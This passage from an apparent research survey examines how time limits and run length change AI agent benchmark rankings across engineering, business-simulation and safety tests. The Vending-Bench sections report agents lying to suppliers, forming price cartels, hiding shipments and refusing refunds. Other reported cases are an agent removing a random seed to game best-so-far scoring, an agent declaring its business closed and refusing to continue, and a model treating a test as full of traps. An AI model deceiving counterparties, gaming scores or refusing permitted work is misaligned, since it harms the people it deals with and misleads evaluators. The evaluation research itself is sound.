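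The extra working time is only one possible reason for the reversal. The second harness also had different prompts, which encouraged models to work in small pieces. Starace and colleagues suspect that these prompts suited o1 better, and that Claude might have stayed ahead if they had only removed the option to stop. Claude's lower score with the second harness supports this, because Claude had rarely stopped early and so had little extra time to gain. Tripling the limit to 36 hours also did little for o1 once it could not quit, raising its score only to 26.0%.

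Newer models show a similar reversal. In *AutoLab*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2026) set 36 tasks, such as speeding up a program or training a small model, with limits of 2 to 12 hours. They ran four models in three harnesses on 25 of the tasks. In a lightweight harness, GPT-5.4 scored 0.50 and Kimi K2.6 scored 0.21. Another harness included instructions not to submit the first working solution and to keep going for a meaningful part of the budget. Kimi led there with 0.64, while GPT-5.4 did slightly worse than in the benchmark's default harness. Kimi's runs also cost about five times as much as in the lightweight harness. As in PaperBench, the instructions and the working time changed together.

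### Newer agents and human solutions

By 2026, agents could beat finished human work on some problems. One AutoLab task gives an agent two hours to speed up attention, a central calculation in language models, on an ordinary processor. The starting program takes about 750 milliseconds, and the human reference solution takes 100. Claude Opus 4.6 got the time down to 18 milliseconds in about 40 minutes, after 44 rounds of changes and tests.

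Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Infrathon*, gave Claude Opus 5.5 a day to compress the data that video-generating models keep in memory about earlier frames. A method designed by people shrinks this data by a factor of 6.82 on average. Claude's final method shrank it by a factor of 19.86 and produced better videos. The benchmark's automatic checker rejected an early submission in which Claude had simply reused the human method's files, downloaded from the internet.

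These results show that an agent can surpass the human baseline within the time limit. Because that baseline is a finished solution, they do not give a crossover point like the one in PaperBench or show how the agent would compare with engineers who had the same extra hours to improve their own work.

### A lead that changes hands

Infrathon contains 25 tasks in making AI systems run faster or use less memory. The time limit is 12 hours for tasks that involve a single operation and 24 hours for those that involve a larger component or a whole training or serving system. Six models tried each task once, for 150 runs in total, and each run's score is its best valid result so far.

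Hu and colleagues converted the results into rank scores to compare models across tasks. The published figures fit a scale that gives 100 points for first place on a task and 0 for sixth, with equal steps in between.

| Share of time limit | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 79.2 | 84.0 |
| 50% | 89.6 | 80.0 |
| 100% | 91.2 | 75.2 |

On this scale, moving up one place on one task adds 0.8 to a model's average. Astra's early lead therefore amounts to a total of six places across the 25 tasks, and Claude's final lead amounts to 20 places. With one run per model and task, the early lead could easily be luck. The two models also ran in different harnesses, which may explain part of the result.

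The overall ranking of the six models was the same at every checkpoint from the halfway point on. But three individual tasks had a different leader at the halfway point than at the end, and two still did at 75% of the time limit.

In 135 of the 150 runs, the agent improved its best score in the second half. Most of these gains were small, with a median of about 3% among runs that already had a positive score, but 33 runs gained more than 10%. In 51 runs, the agent set a new best after a plateau of at least a quarter of the time limit. On the video-memory task, Qwen 3.8 Flash stayed at a score of 6.05 for almost seven hours before reaching 8.58.

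A shorter test would miss more progress on some tasks than on others. The median run reached 90% of its final score after 11.5% of the limit on component tasks, 24.6% on single operations, and 40.8% on whole systems. A test a quarter as long would capture most of the progress in a typical component run but miss much of it in a typical system run.

### A stable top and a changing middle

*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 77 tasks with a three-hour limit. The tasks include repairing scientific software, playing games and rebuilding a program from examples of its output. The researchers scored the work every 30 minutes and counted a task as solved once the model had earned 95% of the marks.

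The top of the ranking settled early. GPT-6 Astra solved 36 tasks by this count, 34 of them within the first hour. Across all models, however, 42% of solutions came after the first hour. Under a one-hour limit, Hunyuan hy4 would rank ninth instead of fourth, and DeepSeek V4 Pro would rank 13th instead of eighth. When these two models solved a task, they typically took more than two hours.

Models in the middle of the table are close together, so a few late solutions can move a model up several places. In the main results, hy4 and Gemini 3.8 Flash each solved 15 tasks and the next model solved 12. The lead changed in Infrathon, but here Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol were too far ahead for the others to overtake, having solved about twice as many tasks as any other model.

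Even the top two, Astra and Sol, swapped places on part of the benchmark. On 47 tasks, nearly all from the benchmark's first version, both averaged a reward of 0.53 after one hour. After three hours, Sol averaged 0.58 and Astra 0.56. Astra stayed first overall because it did much better on the other 30 tasks, which involved rebuilding programs.

### Five models that never swap places

*EdgeBench* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) is a counterexample. It ran five models on 134 tasks in science, software, mathematics, office work and games, with three 12-hour runs for each model on each task. The table gives the average best score so far.

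| Hours run | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 | GLM-5.1 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39.0 | 36.8 | 29.7 | 26.0 | 23.3 |
| 4 | 45.7 | 42.1 | 34.0 | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| 6 | 48.1 | 44.5 | 36.5 | 32.9 | 29.0 |
| 8 | 49.8 | 46.3 | 38.0 | 34.9 | 29.9 |
| 10 | 50.9 | 47.6 | 38.9 | 36.5 | 30.9 |
| 12 | 51.3 | 48.4 | 39.3 | 37.4 | 31.0 |

Every model improved a great deal after the first two hours, but a two-hour test would have produced the same ranking in a sixth of the time. Late progress does not change a ranking if all the models improve by similar amounts.

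The order is likely steady in part because each average covers about 400 runs, compared with 25 in Infrathon, so luck affects the averages much less. Both benchmarks use prompts to keep agents working when they try to stop early, so early stopping doesn't explain the difference between the benchmarks. The table also begins at two hours, so it would not show any earlier reversal.

The order might still change in a longer test. GLM-5.1 was 3.7 points behind GPT-5.4 after two hours and only 1.9 behind after twelve. If it kept closing the gap at the rate of the test's last two hours, it would draw level after about 20 hours. Some of this narrowing may not reflect the models' abilities, because online service interruptions slowed GPT-5.4, especially after the sixth hour.

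### Agents that stop early

When a harness lets agents stop early, many use only part of their time. In *Long-Horizon Scaling*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 665 runs of seven models on AutoLab's tasks and 1,517 public runs of nine models on FrontierSWE, a software-engineering benchmark with a 20-hour limit. In AutoLab, 66% of runs ended because the agent stopped, and half of those agents had used less than a third of their time. In FrontierSWE, 77% of runs ended before the limit, though the records do not show why.

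Agents checked the clock in only about 10% of AutoLab runs. They tended to stop right after a submission, even if it was no better than what they already had. The last submission before a stop was a new best 26% of the time, compared with 47% for the other submissions in the same runs. Most agents ended by claiming that they had finished. In about 11% of cases, the agent stopped without really deciding to, because it announced its next step and then ended its turn, wrote a command as ordinary text, or waited for approval from a user who was not there.

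Zheng and colleagues estimated how many points a run lost by stopping. They compared each stopped run with runs by the same model on the same task that had similar scores when it stopped but kept going. The runs that continued gained another 4.8 points out of 100 on AutoLab and 7.2 on FrontierSWE by the end.

Other agents run out of time before they submit anything. Xu and colleagues read all 302 AutoLab runs that scored zero in their main evaluation. GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 often submitted after very little exploration, while DeepSeek V4 Pro often reached the time limit without submitting. In 9 of its 12 runs on GPU tasks, DeepSeek took fewer than ten actions before time ran out, having spent most of its time reasoning.

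Xu and colleagues conclude that persistence predicts the final score better than the quality of the first attempt does. This is a correlation, and persistence may be partly a result of success, because an agent that is making progress has more reason to continue. Taking more actions also does not guarantee a better result. On one Infrathon task, GLM 5.3 Flash took 1,715 actions and Qwen 3.8 Flash took 884, but Qwen's program ran two and a half times as fast.

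### What counts as time

A test with a time limit in hours measures how fast the service responds as well as how well the model chooses its actions. In Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0, one step, in which the model chooses an action and sees the result, took 23 seconds with MiniMax M3 and 141 seconds with hy4. When hy4 solved a task, it needed a median of 58 steps, fewer than GPT-5.6 Sol's 68. But at that speed, hy4 can take only about 25 steps in an hour, so its low rank in a one-hour test would largely reflect slow responses.

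That matters to a user who needs the result within an hour, but less to one who can run the model on faster hardware. A step limit is more informative for the second user. With 50 steps each, Astra solves 22 tasks, Sol solves 14, and no other model solves more than 10, so Astra and Sol rank first and second under either limit.

Rankings can also depend on whether time is measured as the declared budget, which is how long an agent is allowed to run, or as working time, which is how long it runs before it stops. Zheng and colleagues measured how much each model improved after the first 5% of the budget and divided that gain by each measure of time. The figures below are for AutoLab, in points per full budget, with ranks in brackets.

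| Model | Median share of budget used | Gain per declared budget | Gain per working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 95% | 51.9 (1) | 64.7 (5) |
| GLM-5.2 | 100% | 51.2 (2) | 59.9 (6) |
| Kimi K2.7 | 68% | 49.1 (3) | 71.5 (4) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 64% | 46.4 (4) | 78.6 (3) |
| LongCat-2.0 | 99% | 43.5 (5) | 59.6 (7) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21% | 41.6 (6) | 122.8 (1) |
| GPT-5.5 | 21% | 32.3 (7) | 118.6 (2) |

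Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, the two models that stop earliest, rank in the bottom two by declared time budget but in the top two by working time.

Dividing by working time favours agents that stop early, because progress is usually fastest at the start. Suppose an agent gains 30 points in the first fifth of the budget and would gain 10 more in the rest. Its rate is 150 points per full budget if it stops after a fifth, but 40 if it continues to the end, even though its score is then higher. To check for this effect, Zheng and colleagues compared the models only between 5% and 20% of the budget, when most runs were still going. Gemini was still first and GPT-5.5 was third, so these models do work quickly.

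Early stopping also flattens the average curve of score against time. At time $t$, the average rate of improvement over all runs is

$$S(t)\,g(t),$$

where $S(t)$ is the share of runs still working and $g(t)$ is how fast those runs are improving. On AutoLab, the overall rate fell from 79.7 points per full budget in an early part of the run to 9.1 in a late part. The share still working fell from 0.81 to 0.44, and the rate among those runs fell from 98.3 to 20.5. Measured on a logarithmic scale, the runs that had ended account for 28% of the slowdown. Someone who saw only the average curve might blame all of it on harder problems.

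Benchmarks also differ in what they count toward the time limit. *TML-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on data-analysis tasks with limits of 4, 10 and 20 minutes, excludes the final scoring, but it counts a run as timed out if the agent overruns, even if a submission exists. Infrathon includes the time an agent spends waiting for test results. EdgeBench includes service interruptions, on the grounds that agents in real use face them too. Including interruptions is reasonable for someone choosing a service to buy, but it makes the scores a less direct measure of the models.

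An evaluation's budget can also be set in dollars. In Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0, the third hour accounted for 51% of estimated spending and 21% of solutions. Each step sends the model the whole history of the run, so steps become more expensive as the history grows. Li and colleagues estimate that a solution cost $90 in the first hour and $708 in the third. They did not account for discounts that providers may give on repeated text, so the true difference may be smaller. A dollar limit would cut off expensive models sooner. The full benchmark cost about $285 to run with hy4 and $30,581 with Astra.

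### One long run or several short ones

An evaluator with 12 hours of agent time can use it for one long attempt, or for several shorter attempts and keep the best. A long attempt lets the agent build on what it has learned. Several short attempts give it more chances to find a good approach, but each restart discards the earlier work, as in the doubling trick for bandits.

EdgeBench compared one continuous 12-hour run of Claude Opus 4.8 with the best of six separate two-hour runs on 17 tasks. The continuous run scored 43.0 on average and the best of the six scored 36.1, so the rise over 12 hours did not come only from having more chances to get lucky.

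Infrathon's results were more mixed. Hu and colleagues tested Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 on six tasks, comparing one full-length run with the best of four runs a quarter as long. The best short run reached 102.6% of the long run's performance on single operations, 96.9% on components and 77.3% on whole systems. Astra did better with the long run on all six tasks, but Claude did better with short runs on three. The choice between one long run and several short ones can therefore favour one model over another even when both models get the same total time.

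Zheng and colleagues report that two half-length runs scored 2.5 points higher than one full-length run on AutoLab but 7.3 points lower on FrontierSWE. It is less risky to start a new run only when the agent stops on its own, and to keep the best result. This raised scores by 4.4 points on AutoLab and 3.5 on FrontierSWE without exceeding the original time limit.

Restarting agents that stopped also changed some rankings. On AutoLab, Claude Opus 4.7 led GPT-5.5 by 9.2 points in single runs but trailed it by 3.4 with restarts, though the uncertainty range for that deficit includes a tie. The ranking on FrontierSWE barely changed. These figures come from combining recorded runs, which assumes that an agent would behave the same way if it had less time. That is plausible for agents that rarely check the clock, but Zheng and colleagues did not test it with new runs.

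On AutoLab, continuing a run that seemed stuck beat starting a fresh one by 6.2 points, even after 30% of the budget had passed without improvement. After a long plateau, the next improvement was less likely to come soon, but it was no smaller. Its size depended mainly on how far the run was behind the same model's other runs on the same task. When a run was 10 points further behind, its next improvement was 6.5 points larger on AutoLab and 8.7 points larger on FrontierSWE. An evaluator who ends runs as soon as their scores level off will therefore stop some that could still improve a lot.

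### What best-so-far scoring conceals

Best-so-far scoring assumes that someone will recognise the best version and keep it, which agents do not always do. On AutoLab's attention task, Qwen 3.6 Plus found a faster solution than the one it submitted, but discarded it after wrongly concluding that it broke the rules. Xu and colleagues scored final submissions, so the faster solution did not count.

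Whether restarts look useful can depend on how evaluators score them. The gains of 4.4 and 3.5 points depend on keeping the best result from any attempt. If the harness instead returns the last attempt's result, restarting lowers the score by 7.7 points on AutoLab and 8.6 on FrontierSWE compared with a single run.

A best-so-far curve also cannot show when an agent's later actions lower its score. In 65 runs on Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0, the final reward was clearly lower than it had been after 30 or 60 minutes. Most of these runs were games or puzzles, where a later action can ruin a good position or overwrite useful work. The earlier score is a fair measure only if the user can go back to a copy saved at that point.

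Lucky results are harder to detect because they look like progress. During the development of *EdgeBench*, the researchers asked an agent to write a program that plays the dungeon game NetHack. The agent worked out that more variable results would raise its chance of a very good one, so it removed the fixed random seed that had made every game unfold the same way. Over 311 submissions, its best score was 1,501 and its average was 484. In another development task, a walking robot earned 301.5 on the one course used for scoring but averaged only about 12 over 100 others. The researchers then began scoring such tasks on several hidden seeds.

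This effect can reverse a ranking even if neither policy improves. Suppose a steady policy always scores 80, and an erratic one scores anywhere from 0 to 100 with equal probability. The erratic policy's expected best score after $n$ attempts is $100n/(n+1)$, which is 75 after three attempts, 80 after four and about 83 after five. The steady policy therefore leads in a test of up to three attempts, and the erratic one leads from the fifth, although its average is still 50. A user who can check every attempt and keep the best should prefer the erratic policy when there is time for at least five attempts, but one who has to accept the next attempt should choose the steady policy however long the test is.

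Averaging over separate runs removes some of this luck. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* describes a leaderboard that ranks models by their mean over five runs per task and lists the best and worst of the five. These figures show how much a model's results vary between runs, but not how many submissions it took within a run to reach the score. In one EdgeBench run on reconstructing a gravitational-wave signal, GPT-5.5 made 224 submissions, and only 27 raised its best score by at least 0.1 points.

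## Agents running a simulated business for a year

A best-so-far score often suits engineering work because an agent that spoils a fast program can go back to a saved copy. An agent that runs a business cannot return to last month's bank balance, so its score can fall, and a mistake in the first weeks may still be costing it money at the end of the year.

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gives language models a simulated vending machine to run. The agent starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee. It emails wholesalers, orders stock, instructs a helper program to fill the machine, sets prices and collects the cash. Each of these jobs is simple, but a run lasts up to 2,000 messages and typically uses about 25 million tokens. The agent receives only the last 30,000 tokens of its history as input, though it can keep notes. Its score is its net worth, which is its cash plus its unsold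 stock at wholesale prices.

Each model had five runs. For comparison, one person with no prior knowledge of the task played once, for five hours.

| Player | Average net worth | Worst run | Average day of last sale | Share of run before sales stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 102 | 82% |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 86 | 80% |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 | 67 | 100% |
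| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 35 | 44% |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 | 71 | 73% |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 65 | 50% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest average, but it sold nothing in its worst run. Ranking by worst run puts the human participant first, although each model had more chances to do badly, with five runs to the person's one.

### A misread delivery

Most of the failed runs began with the same small error. A supplier's email gave an expected delivery date, and on that morning the agent assumed that the goods had arrived, though they often came later in the day. The helper program reported that it had nothing to put in the machine, and the agent tried to fix a problem that would have resolved itself if the agent had waited.

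In Sonnet's shortest run, which lasted about 18 simulated days, the agent declared the business closed. When the $2 fee kept leaving its account, it reported the charge to the FBI as a cybercrime and refused to continue. In o3-mini's worst run, the agent misread a delivery and later spent about 1,300 messages writing its commands as ordinary text, which had no effect.

Some agents recovered. In one run, Gemini 2.0 Flash announced at message 245 that its business had failed. More than 800 messages later, it noticed the date on an old delivery email, had the machine filled and made some sales. A test of 1,000 messages would have recorded that run as a complete failure.

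### Ranking the agents before the collapse

In a test of only a few days, the best policy would have been to do nothing. An idle agent starts with $500 and loses $2 a day. An agent that has just paid for its first order has less cash, and the scoring rule doesn't count the stock until it arrives.

Over the next few months, o3-mini looked much better than its final score suggests. Its average net worth rose well at first, then levelled off, and fell around day 150, when the agent was doing very little. In its best run, Sonnet kept to the same daily routine throughout. An earlier comparison would probably have shown the two models closer together. o3-mini also made money more often, in four of its five runs against three for Sonnet.

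Once sales stop, the agent loses only $2 a day, so its score falls slowly after a collapse. The main cost is the profit it would have made if it had kept selling, and a test that ends soon after the collapse will show only a small part of the damage.

The runs also covered different lengths of simulated time, because the limit was on messages, not days. The person's run covered 67 days. Dividing each model's last day of sales by the share of the run completed by then gives an average of about 124 days for Sonnet and 107 for o3-mini. On those estimates, Sonnet gained about $14 a day, the person $5 and o3-mini $4, so the person made money faster than o3-mini despite finishing behind it in the table.

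### Were full context windows to blame?

A language model's context window is the text it can take into account at once, and models often do worse as it fills. Backlund and Petersson compared the day each model's 30,000-token memory filled with the day its sales stopped. Sonnet's memory was full after 51 days on average, but it kept selling until day 102. Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped selling 24 days before its memory was full. Across nine models, the correlation between the two dates was only 0.167.

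That is good evidence against the idea that agents fail because their input keeps growing. It does not rule out forgetting, since old messages start to drop out once the memory is full. In a further experiment, GPT-4o mini did worse with larger memories than with smaller ones, which makes forgetting less likely to be the main cause. But that experiment tested only one weak model, with five runs per setting.

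### Vending-Bench 2

The second version of the test, *Vending-Bench 2*, comes from Backlund and Petersson's company, Andon Labs. It runs each agent for a simulated year unless the agent goes bankrupt. Suppliers may now overcharge, deliver late or go out of business, and customers may demand refunds. The score is the bank balance on the last day and excludes unsold stock. An early score is therefore even less informative than in the first version, because an agent that has just stocked up for a busy month looks poorer than one that has let its shelves empty.

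The best agents no longer collapse. According to Andon Labs, the top models tend to use their tools at a steady rate all year, with no sign of decline. They also find good prices by negotiating persistently or looking for better suppliers.

新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news item, reported that Gemini 4 Carbon led in mid-November 2026 with an average of $16,484, followed by GPT-6 Astra with $15,515. Epoch AI cites an estimate by Andon Labs that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, though this is a calculation and nobody has played out the full year.

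Claude Fable 5.2 came 12th, with $9,628. It had recognised the test and recalled details from the paper on the original version. It treated failing suppliers and complaining customers as possible traps and placed orders too small for wholesale prices, so it paid about 40% more for the same goods. Andon Labs thinks this caution explains only part of the low score. A model that suspects traps in a test may run a real shop differently, so its score may not predict how well it would do there.

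### Lies to suppliers, from the first week

Several of the models that made the most money did so partly by deceiving suppliers. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context window or the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. The company also runs an "arena", where several agents operate machines at the same location and can email and trade with each other.

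| Model | Average balance, running alone | Conduct reported by Andon Labs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for, sold stock it had promised to withdraw |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, hid duplicate shipments, refused most refunds |
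| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds, but rejected collusion about thirty times |

The most profitable model in the table is also the only one with no recorded deception, so deception is not necessary for a high score, though it can still increase profit. According to the website Claude World, an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, got a 40% price cut by falsely telling a supplier that it bought from no one else.

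This conduct can appear early in a run. On day 6 of one run, Opus 5.5 was paying its supplier $1.35 for a soda but told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00, a price it had requested and been refused. The new supplier matched the false price. On day 200 of another run, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as its old distributor's prices. Grok 4.7 misquoted one wholesaler's price to another on day 303. These examples show that agents can lie at any point in the year, but not whether they lie more often as the year goes on.

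The length of the run has a clearer effect on how much a lie saves. If Opus sells ten sodas a day, saving 35 cents on each adds up to $14 over the rest of a ten-day test and about $1,250 over the rest of the year. A policy trained to maximise a year's profit therefore has more to gain from an early lie than one trained on ten-day episodes.

Other misconduct depends on events that a short test may not include. An agent cannot refuse a refund until a customer asks for one, or hide a duplicate shipment until a supplier sends one. Grok recorded a policy of hiding such shipments in its notes, which it could then follow for the rest of the run.

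Price-fixing can begin and break down within days. *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026) describes a July 2026 arena game in which GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell drinks for less than $2.15. Once its rivals agreed, it cut its price to $2.14, and Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. The agents could complain to a simulated management, which always gave the same noncommittal reply and never stepped in. A longer game could matter here because an agent needs time to learn that complaints have no effect.

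Models differ widely in how much they collude and deceive, even when all of them have a simulated year in which to do so. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, but less than its predecessors, and made less money. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that the next model, Fable 5, invented a competing quote and planned to make a rival dependent on it for supplies. Fable 5 was the only one of three models to start price-fixing in the arena.

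### A start-up with delayed returns

A vending machine can start to earn within days of its first delivery, but many businesses have to spend for much longer before they earn anything. *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) simulates one such business, a subscription-software company that an agent runs for 500 days, starting with $1 million and no customers. The agent sets prices, buys advertising, funds research and negotiates with large clients. Costs often come at once, while the revenue arrives weeks later. Overspending or poor service can also do damage later, as customers cancel and the company's reputation suffers. The score is the cash left on the last day, and the run ends early if cash falls below zero.

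Sixteen models had three runs each. These are some of the results.

| Policy | Bankrupt runs | Average days survived | Final cash, best run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | – | – | $15.76 million |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 of 3 | 462 | $12.63 million |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2 of 3 | 294 | $11.31 million |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 of 3 | 378 | $2.40 million |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 0 of 3 | 500 | $0.37 million |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 3 | 401 | $0.03 million |
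| Grok 4.20 | 3 of 3 | 36 | 0 |

Only three models ever finished with more than they started with, and none matched a simple program that kept prices fixed and concentrated on a few groups of customers. That program had an advantage because the researchers tried many settings for it and reported the best.

GPT-5.5's result can depend heavily on when it is scored. It held $6.58 million at one point, but its best completed run ended with $33,000. A best-so-far score would still have counted the $6.58 million.

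The researchers also shortened the simulation to 50 days and told the agents to maximise their cash over that period. None of the models they tested ended with more than the starting $1 million. Chen and colleagues conclude that today's models are weak even at short-term goals. The short test leaves much less time for a strategy to go wrong, but also much less time to earn back what the agent spends. With monthly billing, a customer who joins on day 20 pays only once or twice before the end. The result would be stronger evidence of weak planning if a simple rule could make a profit in 50 days.

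A short test can therefore underrate agents, as it did with the late-starting policy B in the first section, and it can also hide their later failures.

The agents knew the deadline, so the 50-day runs are not equivalent to the first 50 days of the long ones. Knowing the deadline can also affect how an agent acts in a long run. In its best run, GPT-5.6 Sol built up customers quickly and then let their number fall to zero by day 420, leaving the company with $11 million and no business. This barely lowered its score, which counts only cash, but an owner who expected the company to trade for another year would consider the result worse.

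### When spending least wins

Early costs decided the ranking even more clearly in a test with real money. For Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three models each started five online businesses with $1,000 apiece. The businesses ran for 77 hours, and all 15 lost money (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*).

GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89 and no sales. Claude Fable 5.2 made 11 sales and lost $203 per business, while Gemini 4 Neon made one sale and lost $256. An agent that spent nothing would have beaten all three. Over 77 hours, the ranking mostly measures how little each model spent, and we can't tell from it whether Claude's customers would eventually have repaid the cost of finding them.

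### What three or five runs can settle

Year-long simulations are expensive, so developers run few of them. Andon Labs reports that one year of Vending-Bench 2 costs about $104 in fees with GPT-6 Sol and $810 with Astra. Most entries on the Vending-Bench 2 leaderboard are based on five runs, while EdgeBench's steady ranking was based on about 400 runs per model.

An occasional collapse can easily fail to show up in a few runs. If a model fails in one run out of five on average, the chance of seeing no failure is 33% in five runs and 51% in three. One lucky run can also make a weak model look capable. In the original test, Gemini 1.5 Flash averaged $572 because one run did well, while the other four failed within days without a sale.

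Small gaps on the leaderboard are weak evidence that one model is better than another. In September 2026, Claude Opus 5 stood at $11,182 ± $2,094 and Claude Opus 4.7 at $10,937 ± $1,181, which is effectively a tie. Astra's $4,333 lead over Opus 5 is harder to judge because its significance depends on what the ± figures measure. If they are the spread between single runs, the lead is about four times its standard error and very unlikely to be luck. If they are the standard errors of the averages, the lead is less than twice its standard error and could be luck.

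The ranking can also change when the agents compete directly. Opus 5 made more than GPT-5.6 Sol when each ran alone, but Sol finished ahead in the July arena round, with about $7,400 to Opus 5's $7,000, according to TechFeed.

Ranking models in CEO-Bench by their best run leaves out most of the risk. GPT-5.6 Sol comes second by best run, but its other two runs went bankrupt at around day 190. If bankruptcy counts as zero, Sol's median result is zero, below that of Qwen 3.7 Max, which survived all three runs. Someone who could start three companies and keep the best might still choose Sol, but someone running only one might prefer Qwen. All three runs of each model used the same random seed, so they do not show whether either choice would still make sense in a different simulated market.

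## Safety tests that give different answers when they run longer

Many safety tests fail a run if the model breaks a rule even once. Good conduct later in the run doesn't cancel the violation, so the failure rate can only rise or stay level as runs get longer. A 10-turn test and a 50-turn test can therefore produce very different failure rates for a model whose conduct never changes. Whether they also rank models differently depends on when in a run the violations tend to happen.

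### How small risks accumulate

Violations accumulate like the errors in the running-sum task in the first section. If a model breaks a rule with the same probability $p$ on every turn, independently of the other turns, the chance of at least one violation in $n$ turns is $1-(1-p)^n$.

If hazard rates are constant, running a test longer never changes which model is more likely to have failed. A model with a 1% chance of failing each turn is less likely to have failed than one with a 2% chance, whatever the number of turns. The policy in the first section that could break permanently did lose its lead with a constant hazard rate, but only because the policies were ranked by earnings rather than failures, and it earned more per step until it broke.

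The situation is different when the hazard rate changes during the test. Suppose Model A breaks a rule with probability 1% on every turn. Model B never breaks it in the first 20 turns, but breaks it with probability 3% on each turn after that.

| Turns | Model A has failed | Model B has failed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 0% |
| 20 | 18.2% | 0% |
| 29 | 25.3% | 24.0% |
| 30 | 26.0% | 26.3% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 59.9% |

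B is the riskier model on each turn from turn 21, but its total does not overtake A's until turn 30.

Repeating a 10-turn test of B will not reveal a violation, no matter how many times it is run, because B commits none in its first 10 turns. For A, five 10-turn runs are as likely to reveal a violation as one 50-turn run, because all of A's turns are alike.

Rankings can also reverse without any change in how a model behaves during a run, if some scenarios are harder than others. Suppose Model D fails on the first turn in 5% of scenarios and never fails in the rest, while Model E has a 2% chance of failing on every turn of every scenario. E has failed in fewer runs than D after two turns (4.0% versus 5%), but in more after three (5.9% versus 5%). D's average hazard rate drops to zero after the first turn because the scenarios it cannot handle have already ended in failure.

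### The same agents with more turns

*BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 language models as agents in simulated workplaces, where they handled files, payments and approvals. Another model played the user, and in adversarial runs it tried to get the agent to break workplace policy. The researchers checked what the agent did as well as what it said. Runs lasted 14.7 turns on average. The table shows the share of adversarial runs that ended in unsafe conduct for five of the models.

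| Model | 1 turn | 4 turns | 8 turns | Full run | Full run, user does not adapt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 1% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 1% | 2% | 4% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 5% | 11% | 17% | 22% | 11% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12% | 24% | 33% | 41% | 25% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 18% | 35% | 47% | 58% | 37% |

A one-turn test would have missed most of the unsafe conduct for every model. It would still have ranked the 13 models correctly, because no two of them swap places at any test length, although some are tied in the shorter tests.

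The rates also rise more slowly than they would if the hazard rate were constant. With a 5% chance of failing on every turn, GPT-4o would have failed in 19% of runs after four turns and 34% after eight. The observed rates were 11% and 17%. Assuming the shorter tests resemble the opening turns of the longer ones, GPT-4o's hazard rate fell from 5% on the first turn to a little over 2% per turn on turns 2 to 4, and about 1.7% per turn on turns 5 to 8.

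The more likely explanation is that some scenarios were much harder for GPT-4o than others, as with Model D, not that it became more careful. Asif and colleagues also repeated each combination of scenario and attack. GPT-4o failed on 23% of the combinations in one try, and failed at least once on 51% in ten tries. If every combination had carried the same 23% risk on each try, GPT-4o would have failed at least once on about 93% of them in ten tries.

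Their data on the timing of failures seem to point the other way. Of 16 unsafe runs, none failed in the first four turns, half had failed by turn 11, and the last failed on turn 19. Those runs cannot be typical, since GPT-4o reached half its final unsafe rate within four turns. We also can't calculate a hazard rate from failed runs alone, because they leave out the runs that stayed safe.

The last column of the table helps explain why more turns lead to more failures. Normally the simulated user reads the agent's latest reply before writing the next message. In the control, it doesn't see that reply, so a longer run gives it more attempts but no chance to adapt. The user's first message cannot depend on any reply, so the first-turn failure rate should be about the same in both versions. If so, extra attempts account for 6 points of GPT-4o's rise from 5% to 22%, and adaptation accounts for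 the other 11. For Haiku, extra attempts add 13 points and adaptation adds 16. These figures may overstate the effect of adaptation, because messages that ignore the agent's replies may also be less coherent and so easier to resist.

Lasting effects of earlier actions also add to the risk. When Asif and colleagues used a text-only version in which actions changed nothing from one turn to the next, the unsafe rate fell from 22% to 15% for GPT-4o and from 41% to 30% for Haiku.

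### Four turns against ten

Jia, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, tested agents on 1,072 scenarios with a limit of four turns. To find out whether the limit hid failures, they ran 180 scenarios, each with one of five models, with limits of both four and ten turns.

| Type of failure tested | Scenarios | Unsafe, 4-turn limit | Unsafe, 10-turn limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-horizon instability | 35 | 62.9% | 80.0% |
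| Objective drift | 35 | 62.9% | 62.9% |
| The 14 other types | 110 | 30.9% | 35.5% |
| All | 180 | 43.3% | 49.4% |

Long-horizon instability means an agent becomes unreliable over many steps, for example by continuing after errors have built up. Objective drift means the agent gradually replaces its original task with another.

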